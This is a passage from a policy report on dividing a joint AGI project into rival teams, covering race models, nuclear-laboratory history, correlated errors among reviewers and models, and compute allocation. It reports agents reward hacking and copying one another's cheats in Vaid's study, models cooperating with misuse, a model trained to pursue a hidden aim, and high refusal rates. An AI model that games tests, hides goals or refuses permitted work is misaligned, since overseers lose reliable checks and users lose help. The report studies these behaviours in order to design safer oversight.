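Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. The average gap between the top two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), or *µ*/3 for two teams and *µ*/6 for five. When nobody knows any team's capability, dropping a precaution improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from its own lower safety only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

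Information raises the risk because it lets teams react to a close rival. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to have a chance, and a leader that learns a rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams run a 42 per cent risk if both capabilities are known to both teams and a 33 per cent risk if each team knows only its own. Knowing everyone's capability is not always worse, as the right half of the table shows.

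Adding teams can sometimes even reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five is rarely weak. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that anyone who divided teams for this reason would have to make sure the resulting teams did not remember each other's capabilities. A joint project that recruited staff from a few laboratories and then divided them could hardly ensure this.

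Later work changes some of these results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the outcome, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by dropping a precaution, and the risk usually falls. If a small lead decides the race, it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If luck matters more, sharing this information is safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

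Early research depends heavily on luck, whereas scaling up a method that already works is more predictable. On this view, rivalry between teams should become more dangerous as the large training run approaches, which favours merging the teams before then. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results on fission while the prospects of a bomb were very uncertain, and secrecy and haste followed once success looked likely.

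Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too. Each team gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities and both affect the outcome equally, safety can fall by a quarter at *e* = 0.5 and by half at *e* = 1. This version is closer to a joint AI project than the original, because a losing team would also have trained powerful models, and one could escape or be stolen before the project's leaders chose a winner.

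### Dividing one pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues treated each team's capability as given, but a joint project would divide resources that one team could have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

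The assumption of a fixed pool fits a joint project better than it fits the AI industry, where a new company usually brings new investors and chips. In a hypothetical project with 100 units of compute, a single team uses 60 for capabilities and 40 for safety. If the leaders split the project into two teams with 50 units each, both might use 35 for capabilities for fear of falling behind the other. The total compute used for safety would then fall from 40 units to 30.

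Other assumptions in the model fit a joint project less well. The firms in the model choose their own balance between speed and safety, and they gain a great deal by being first. A project's leaders could reserve compute for safety work, check how teams used it, and decide what the first team gets. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's school also reports that when there are few competitors, giving each one more money can improve safety, because they can afford both safety and speed. If that holds inside a project, two well-funded teams would be safer than five poor ones, both because there are fewer of them and because each has more money.

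Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removes the competition for resources by letting every laboratory keep its own compute. Two reasons to race remain. One is the contest, because arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize. The other is that a laboratory's speed endangers everyone, but with *N* laboratories each takes account of only 1/*N* of the danger it adds. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a laboratory will accept it:

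*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories and Gan's values of 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5, the required reduction is about 0.083. If one body set the same pace for all three, it would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, about 33 times smaller.

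Gan's model assumes a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe when three laboratories race. The risk would be 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four. With three, a common rule on research speed lowers the risk to 6 per cent, while removing the contest but letting each laboratory set its own pace lowers it to 12 per cent. If the racing risk is only 25 per cent, the same two changes lower it to about 4 and 10 per cent. The inputs come largely from a scenario, so the size of these effects is much less certain than their direction.

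A joint project that rewarded winners and losers equally would therefore remove much of the reason to race, but not all of it, because each of three teams would still ignore two-thirds of the danger its research created for the project. If each laboratory instead took full account of the danger it added but still competed for the prize, Gan's 75 per cent would fall only to 33 per cent. The two reasons to race strengthen each other, so both are worth tackling.

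### What a shared result changes

A joint project's most direct way of lowering enmity is to own whatever its teams build. If the losing team can use the winner's model, and its country receives the same access and income either way, the team loses only the private rewards of winning, such as credit, careers and influence. Suppose those rewards make up 30 per cent of the value of winning. Then *e* is 0.3, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.67. The risk is 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent between complete enemies.

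Complete safety would require the private part to be no larger than the lead, and leads inside a project are likely to be small because teams that start from the same code, data and research will have similar abilities. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as rivals' technologies become more alike. It also finds that firms may instead wait, hoping to learn for free from a rival's experiments. A project could have both problems, with teams rushing towards the final comparison while each leaves the expensive preliminary work to the others.

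Sharing everything would avoid the first problem. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capabilities findings immediately, none can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's technology, so each takes account of all the danger it adds. Gan cautions that delaying publication or keeping some research private brings back some of the competition.

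Partial sharing could therefore be the worst arrangement. If teams share their basic code but keep their latest improvements secret, they will be close rivals who can still gain by cutting corners. Competing teams that start with the same code and hide their work until a final comparison would be in nearly the same position. But if teams share everything and see each other's work every day, they may stop pursuing different approaches.

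National teams put the most strain on the sharing of results. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some people believe the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world. They also expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. A government that thought this way might see almost no value in a rival team's success, even if the treaty entitled that government to a share, because it would doubt that the winner would honour the treaty. Physical guarantees, such as dividing the encrypted weights among members, would reduce this enmity more than a promise to share.

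Giving teams a common employer reduces rivalry less than giving them a shared result. The employer can promise the losing team work on the winning design and decide what counts towards promotion, but such rules reduce hostility only if staff believe the employer will keep to them. Researchers on secondment still depend on their home company or state for their next job. At Los Alamos, the men running the gun and implosion work had the same employer and still did not get along.

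### When teams can see each other's work

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose their level of safety once and never respond to what the others do. Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing its capability, and can make a race less dangerous.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that each choose when to stop development for good. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each firm knows immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point at which a firm would stop even if it assumed that its rival would make no further progress. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, stopping first looks like a mistake, and both may continue until disaster. Both also race until disaster if each thinks it likely that the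 other will never stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down or speed up again at any time. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden for a while. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. AI companies have this problem because they use models internally before releasing them.

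A joint project could do much better than rival companies, since a central record of computing jobs would show within minutes whether a team had paused. The project could let every team see that record but show test scores only to the leadership. Teams would then know that the others had stopped without knowing exactly how far ahead or behind they were. This arrangement would be imperfect, because engineers talk to each other and a team could make progress through small experiments that looked harmless in the record.

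Seeing a rival cut corners may encourage a team to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

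Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice, other things being equal, though this result was exploratory. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they were not. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both sides had just played safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

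Volunteers playing for small sums, with only their own winnings at risk, are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, but it is plausible that people copy shortcuts they see their rivals take. If so, leaders who make work visible also have to act on what they see, because teams that saw a rival skip a check and still win the training run would have good reason to skip theirs next time.

### A manager who can stop everyone

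A project's director can stop all the teams together, which no company can do to its competitors. This removes the fear that a cautious team will be the only one to slow down, though it does not lower enmity. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. The risk falls to 6 per cent when all three follow the rule.

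The director may not want to use this power, especially if the project is racing an outside rival. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a US project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. The same pressure could make a director tolerate shortcuts from the faster team. A director who wanted to stop would also need to control the data centres, because in a project of national teams a government could leave its own running.

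A director can also set a minimum level of safety instead of stopping work. In the race model, a minimum of 0.9 would limit the risk to 10 per cent, however small the lead or great the enmity. But someone would have to measure safety well enough to disqualify a team that fell short. If the director could check only the paperwork, teams would compete by cutting any safety work the paperwork did not cover.

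### Los Alamos and Livermore

The US government has had two rival laboratories designing nuclear weapons since 1952. For more than fifty years the University of California managed both for the government, and a successful design from either went into the same arsenal. The government also approved every nuclear test. The laboratories' history is therefore a real test of whether rivalry stays safe when teams have a common manager, a shared result and someone who can stop them both.

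Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, thought the laboratory was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. He campaigned for a second laboratory, with help from the physicist Ernest Lawrence. The government's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952 under Herbert York, who was 30. Two months later Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, so Teller's main complaint was already much weaker by the time Livermore tested anything.

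Livermore's first tests went badly. In March and April 1953 it exploded two devices containing uranium hydride, and each produced about as much energy as 200 tons of TNT, far less than the designers had expected. The first did not destroy the whole tower it stood on. In April 1954 Livermore's first hydrogen device reached 110 kilotons, about a tenth of the predicted yield. The laboratory's first successful tests came in 1955.

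Livermore had deliberately tried designs that differed from those of Los Alamos, which fits the idea that a team that is behind takes bigger gambles. But the gamble was mainly on whether the designs would work, and a weak explosion at a remote test site wasted money and embarrassed the laboratory. An AI team that caught up by dropping precautions would be gambling with everyone's safety. Staff at Livermore still joked that the Soviets were the competition and Los Alamos was the enemy, even though the government kept funding Livermore after three failures, which probably lowered the stakes between the laboratories.

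The laboratories competed most directly for weapon assignments. When the armed forces wanted a new warhead, both could propose designs, and the government chose one laboratory to develop it. At a Navy study in the summer of 1956, Teller predicted that a warhead of about one megaton could soon be made small enough for a submarine-launched missile. Los Alamos was more cautious. The Navy planned its Polaris missile around the smaller warhead, and Livermore got the assignment. Submarines were carrying the weapon by the end of 1960, although the first version yielded only about 600 kilotons.

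As well as speed, the rivalry produced a flawed warhead. In October 1958 Livermore tested whether an accident that set off the warhead's explosive at a single point would cause a nuclear explosion. It did, with a force of about 100 tons of TNT. A moratorium on nuclear tests began about two weeks later, so the designers could not test a safer version. Instead, they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, and a motor was supposed to pull it out before use. The wires became brittle in storage, and in the 1960s engineers concluded that many of the warheads would not work.

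A contest that rewards bold promises may have contributed to these problems. But the Navy was also in a hurry after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the moratorium prevented a better repair. Los Alamos had doubts about the safety of some of its own weapons in the same period. The Polaris warhead therefore shows the risk a customer takes when it builds its plans around the more optimistic bidder, but it is only weak evidence that rivalry made designers careless.

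The moratorium shows the advantage of having a manager who can stop everyone. Both laboratories stopped nuclear testing at the same time, so neither fell behind the other. That power has a limit, because staff can lobby the people who hold it. Teller campaigned against a test ban, and in 1963 he urged the Senate to reject the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Two warheads from the 1980s suggest that the customer's priorities can affect a design more than competition between laboratories does. Livermore's warhead for the Air Force's MX missile used an explosive that is very hard to set off by fire or impact. Los Alamos knew how to use the safer explosive and had put it in bombs for aircraft, but its warhead for the Navy's Trident II used a more sensitive one, which allowed a lighter weapon, because the Navy cared more about weight and range. Rival teams in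 an AI project would likewise compete on whatever the leaders rewarded, so a contest judged mainly on capability would produce capable designs that were only as safe as the rules required.

After the US stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the weapons laboratories shifted from competing to design new weapons towards checking existing ones. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined this change in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Explosive tests had been the ultimate check on a design. Without them, the government relied much more on experts at each laboratory to review the other's work. The committee found this peer review healthy, but worried that designers had too little practice at creating new weapons. It recommended a series of competitions in which the laboratories would design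 and build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. None of the prototypes would enter the arsenal.

Such a competition keeps the practice and the comparison but removes the main prize. An AI project could copy it during research by having teams build medium-sized models that nobody would scale up or release. The peer review would be harder to copy. By 2015 Los Alamos and Livermore each had long-standing responsibility for particular weapons, so criticising the other's design did not usually decide which laboratory had a future. Two AI teams competing for the same training run would review each other's designs before the project chose between them, and each would gain if its criticism got the other's design rejected.

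## Whether separate teams catch each other's errors

A rival team has a motive to look for faults, but it may have made the same mistakes itself. Researchers call errors correlated when two checkers tend to make them together. Suppose two teams each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both miss it is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the formula reduces to *p*<sup>2</sup>. If *r* is 1, it reduces to *p*, and the second team never finds a fault the first one missed. The table assumes that each team misses 10 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of sound designs, with the same correlation between teams for both kinds of error.

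| Correlation | Both teams miss a fault | At least one team raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the correlation between two teams' misses is 0.5, the second team catches a little under half of the faults the first one misses. A single team that halved its own miss rate would do slightly better, probably at a lower cost. Two teams whose misses are independent catch far more, but a project that stops whenever either team objects will also stop more often for no good reason.

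### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming for software that must not fail. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This should make the software very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

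Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th version that they trusted. Six of the students' versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests.

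However, two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight versions failed at once. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so attending the same university does not explain the shared failures. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees.

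About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that compilers and ordinary tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, after two AI teams have each tested their models thoroughly, their remaining errors will be more similar than their original ones.

The same data also support using separate teams. An average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, but two versions picked at random failed together only about 13 times. Comparing their outputs would therefore have exposed about 98 per cent of an average version's failures. One bad program accounts for half of all the failures, but without it the figure would still be at least 96 per cent. The correlation between two versions' failures was only about 0.02. When failures are this rare, even a small correlation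 makes joint failures many times more common than they would be if versions failed independently, but a second version is still very useful.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The bigger difference from an AI project is that every version had to produce the same 241 exact results in each test, so any disagreement was obvious. Two teams that each judge a model "probably safe" may have reached that view through the same mistake, and their reports would not reveal it.

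### Mistakes that AI models share

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. AI models now write code so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code. But versions from similar models may share more errors than the students' programs did.

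*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so about 60 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so the errors that remain as models improve may be more likely to be shared.

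*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A joint project should not let its teams settle a safety question by voting, because the one team that disagrees may be right. Its leaders would do better to investigate every disagreement.

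Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from different questions, and unforeseeable events raise the correlation for both people and models.

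A project could measure how much its own models' errors overlap before relying on one model to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method. Two models each answer a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers, and the researchers count the pairs in which both models are wrong in the same way. They compare this count with the number expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models make the same mistake. This separates questions that mislead models in general from faults specific to the two models.

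All these studies used questions with known answers, so they do not directly measure how often models overlook the same flaw in an AI system. But they suggest that separate offices, budgets and directors will not keep two teams independent if both use the same AI models as researchers. The teams might ask one model to write their training code, design their safety tests and summarise the results. If each team misses 10 per cent of faults, including 6 per cent because of a blind spot in the shared model, and their other misses are independent, about 6.2 per cent of faults will be missed by both teams. If all their misses were independent, the figure would be 1 per cent.

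Using another model for checking could help even if that model is weaker. When two checkers have different miss rates, *p* and *q*, the chance that both miss a fault is

*pq* + *r* √(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*))

If a project's best model misses 10 per cent of faults, adding an equally good checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.77 with the first model's will leave 7.9 per cent of faults undetected. A checker that misses 20 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first model's, will leave 3.2 per cent. Merging the leading developers could make this less correlated checker hard to find, because the project would tend to replace several families of models with one. The project could keep older models from each founding company running for reviews, although they might be too weak to understand the newest designs.

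### ATLAS and CMS

CERN has both the ATLAS and CMS detectors partly so that each team can check the other's results. Both detectors record proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, but they have different magnets and measure particles' energy in different ways. About 3,000 scientists work on each, and the two collaborations analyse their data separately.

In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS both announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson that theorists had predicted in 1964. ATLAS put its mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS at 125.3 GeV. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV, so they agreed. CMS physicists did not look at the crucial part of their data until they had fixed their method, so that they could not adjust the method towards the answer they hoped for. An error in one detector or one team's analysis could hardly have produced the same particle in both experiments.

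In December 2015 the two collaborations agreed again, but on a false signal. Both saw slightly more pairs of photons than expected near 750 GeV, which might have meant a new heavy particle. After allowing for all the masses they had searched, ATLAS physicists calculated that chance would produce an excess that large about once in 40 searches. The excess at CMS was weaker and would have attracted little attention alone. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what the particle might be. By August 2016 the detectors had recorded four to five times as much new data, and the excess had disappeared.

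Both teams had been unlucky in the same place, though neither had made a mistake, and only more data could reveal this. The same problem could arise with AI. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations and two teams each run 1,000 tests, there is an 82 per cent chance that neither will see it. A third team running another 1,000 tests would lower that chance only to 74 per cent, whereas a single team running 50,000 tests would lower it to less than 1 per cent.

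ATLAS and CMS also have advantages that competing AI teams would lack. Each collaboration needs few extra resources to confirm the other's discovery, because the accelerator keeps supplying both with collisions. They also measure the same particle, while two AI teams would build different models. Showing that one team's model is safe would provide little evidence that the other's is, so the teams would have to examine each other's work directly.

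### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested its rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Each company used the other's ordinary developer API, with some safety filters relaxed. It could send questions and study the responses, but not inspect the weights, training data or code.

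Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies found weaknesses but no serious misalignment in any model. Anthropic simulated situations in which a model might help with misuse, flatter a user, sabotage a task or try to preserve itself. The reasoning model o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused fewer and made more errors.

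Anthropic found harmful behaviour in models that OpenAI had already tested and released. This supports the case for outside checks, though it is unclear how much of the behaviour OpenAI already knew about. The companies also had modest aims. eWeek reports that OpenAI wanted to identify the models' tendencies and did not try to fully assess the threats they posed. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

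Deeper access would probably have revealed more. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are too few to prove this, but the result suggests that a joint project should let reviewers see how a model was made.

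Rivals can also withdraw cooperation. In August 2025, before the two companies published their results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A joint project's founding agreement could guarantee access for safety testing, so that no team could end it during a dispute.

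### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reviewers need to see each other's work, but AI agents may copy the faults in whatever they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty visible test that a correct program would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests, but they could submit honest code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

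When Vaid had agents work alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, gave each team a shared record of its members' submissions, and added an instruction saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

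Cheating spread even when the reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating submissions, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one of these submissions in the record also cheated. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an accepted cheat looks like permission, and even a rejected one shows other agents code that passes the faulty test.

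In networks of 256 agents that each saw six neighbours' work, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents copied such a cheat, while 20 per cent copied one with no label.

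Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those who had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

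These results give a joint project a reason to keep its teams' working records apart, because agents that never see a cheat cannot copy it. But separation would not stop agents from starting to cheat independently. If each agent has a 33 per cent chance of cheating at the outset, and the agents act independently, a team of four has an 80 per cent chance of including at least one that cheats. Two separate teams with the same model, instructions and faulty check would probably both include a cheating agent within one round.

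Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. A joint project could apply this between teams by sharing warnings immediately and code only after a check, though the delay would lose some of the benefit of open collaboration. The evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 used only one model. Agents doing months of AI research might behave better or worse.

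### Rival builders or dedicated checkers

A project that wants independent criticism could set up a permanent group whose only job is to check the builders' work, instead of funding a second team of builders. OpenAI's preparedness team did this kind of work, assessing whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to prevent them.

On 15 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget accepted the denial and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding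 that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its own article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The change also fits a wider move at OpenAI, which had merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). According to 龙 in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a Chinese account of the Financial Times article, co-founder Greg Brockman said the company needed stronger safeguards and was building research, safety and security more deeply into model development.

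There are good arguments both for a central team and for placing specialists with the people who build the models. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that its staff may write their assessments far from the people who know the models. Specialists who sit with the builders can see a problem while it is still easy to fix. But then nobody may have the whole picture, and the specialists may work for managers who want to release the product. A central team also gives regulators and other staff a named group to hold responsible.

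OpenAI's later conduct is inconclusive. In early August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. It did so after the reported break-up of its preparedness team, so a separate team may not have been necessary. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the finding may have relied on methods the preparedness team had developed.

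In a joint project, rival building teams would understand a new design better than a permanent checking team, whose knowledge of how to build the newest models gradually goes out of date. Rivals can also exchange samples of finished work, as the laboratories in the Human Genome Project did. But rivals have their own model to finish. Unlike the American weapons laboratories that review each other's work, they would also be judging a competitor for the same training run. A checking team isn't competing for that run and needs only a fraction of the staff and compute of a building team.

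The project could also place checkers among the builders without putting them under the builders' managers. A separate office would hire them, set their pay and promotion, and report to the member governments. Builders could spend a year or two in the office before returning to their teams, which would keep the office's knowledge current. They might hesitate to criticise colleagues they would soon rejoin, so the office would need some permanent senior staff. It would also need its own AI model, because checkers who relied on the builders' model would miss the same errors it did.

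### Sagan's objection to redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies nuclear accidents, argues that extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) he gives three reasons. People may do less because they assume someone else will catch the error. An organisation that feels protected may take larger risks. Every added safeguard also makes the system more complicated, which can cause failures nobody foresaw.

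The US Air Force had a backup for its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland that created a new way for the warning system to fail. It kept a B-52 bomber flying near the radar so that, if communications failed, the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if they had, commanders might have lost contact with both the base and the bomber and taken the accident for the start of a war.

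Complacency can cancel the benefit of a second AI team. Suppose one careful team misses 10 per cent of faults. If the project adds another team and both relax until each misses 20 per cent, 12 per cent of faults will get past both when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The project would be less safe than it was with one team, despite paying for two. If the teams' errors were independent, only 4 per cent would get past both, so the second team would still make the project safer.

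Sagan also warns that adding guards adds potential traitors. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. In a joint project, each reviewer who can copy the weights is another possible thief. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them each year, 50 reviewers add an annual risk of about 5 per cent. This risk is a reason against giving reviewers the deep access that helped them find the hidden aim. To reduce it, the project could let reviewers run experiments on the weights inside a secure site without being able to copy them.

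Supporters of redundancy reply that some dangerous organisations use it well. Todd La Porte's group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, where several people watch each landing and even junior crew can stop operations if they see a hazard. The crews train constantly, and mistakes show up within seconds. An AI project would get much slower feedback, because a hidden fault might not cause trouble until months after release.

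The project's leaders could get faster feedback by training a model with a known flaw, sending it to both teams among the genuine models, and recording whether each team finds it. This would measure each team's miss rate and, after enough trials, the correlation between their errors. It would also discourage complacency, because reviewers would know that even a model the other team had passed might contain a planted flaw. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that the teams could find natural flaws.

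## Rules for dividing budget and computing power

What teams must do to get more compute partly determines how carefully they look for faults and how quickly they build. Most AI laboratories have less compute than their researchers want. Fortune (2026) reports that chips are scarce even for Nvidia's researchers, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI has called allocating them "pain and suffering". A joint project would have the same shortage, and governments as well as researchers would be asking for more.

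Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, has about 150 researchers who share thousands of chips. At any moment, they want two to three times as many chips as Ai2 has. Ai2 used to run jobs in order of priority, and its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how researchers responded. Eventually every job that ran was labelled high priority. Some researchers also started jobs that did nothing, to hold chips they might need later. Ai2 then gave important projects their own chips, but a project's chips stood idle whenever it had nothing ready to run.

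Ai2 now gives each project a share of chip time instead of particular chips. Managers set the shares in advance according to the impact they expect from each project, and the scheduler uses the shares to choose among waiting jobs. Ai2's researchers had one employer and mostly worked on different things, so they had less reason to exaggerate their needs than rival teams building the same kind of model would.

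### Shares, milestones and markets

The simplest rule is to give every team an equal share. Teams then gain little by lobbying, and a team with an unfashionable approach can continue after early failures, but so can a team that has stopped learning anything. The rule also rewards creating more teams. If three teams each have a third of the compute and one splits in two, the two new teams will together have half the compute. Member states might therefore demand teams of their own.

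Allocating compute according to past results moves it towards teams that have used it well, but can also make an advantage gained by luck permanent. Suppose three equally good teams start with equal shares, one scores 10 per cent higher than the others by luck, and the leaders divide compute in proportion to the scores. The lucky team's share rises from 33 to 35 per cent. If results are proportional to compute, it will score 10 per cent higher next time without any luck, and keep its larger share. The leaders could avoid this by comparing teams on their results per unit of compute.

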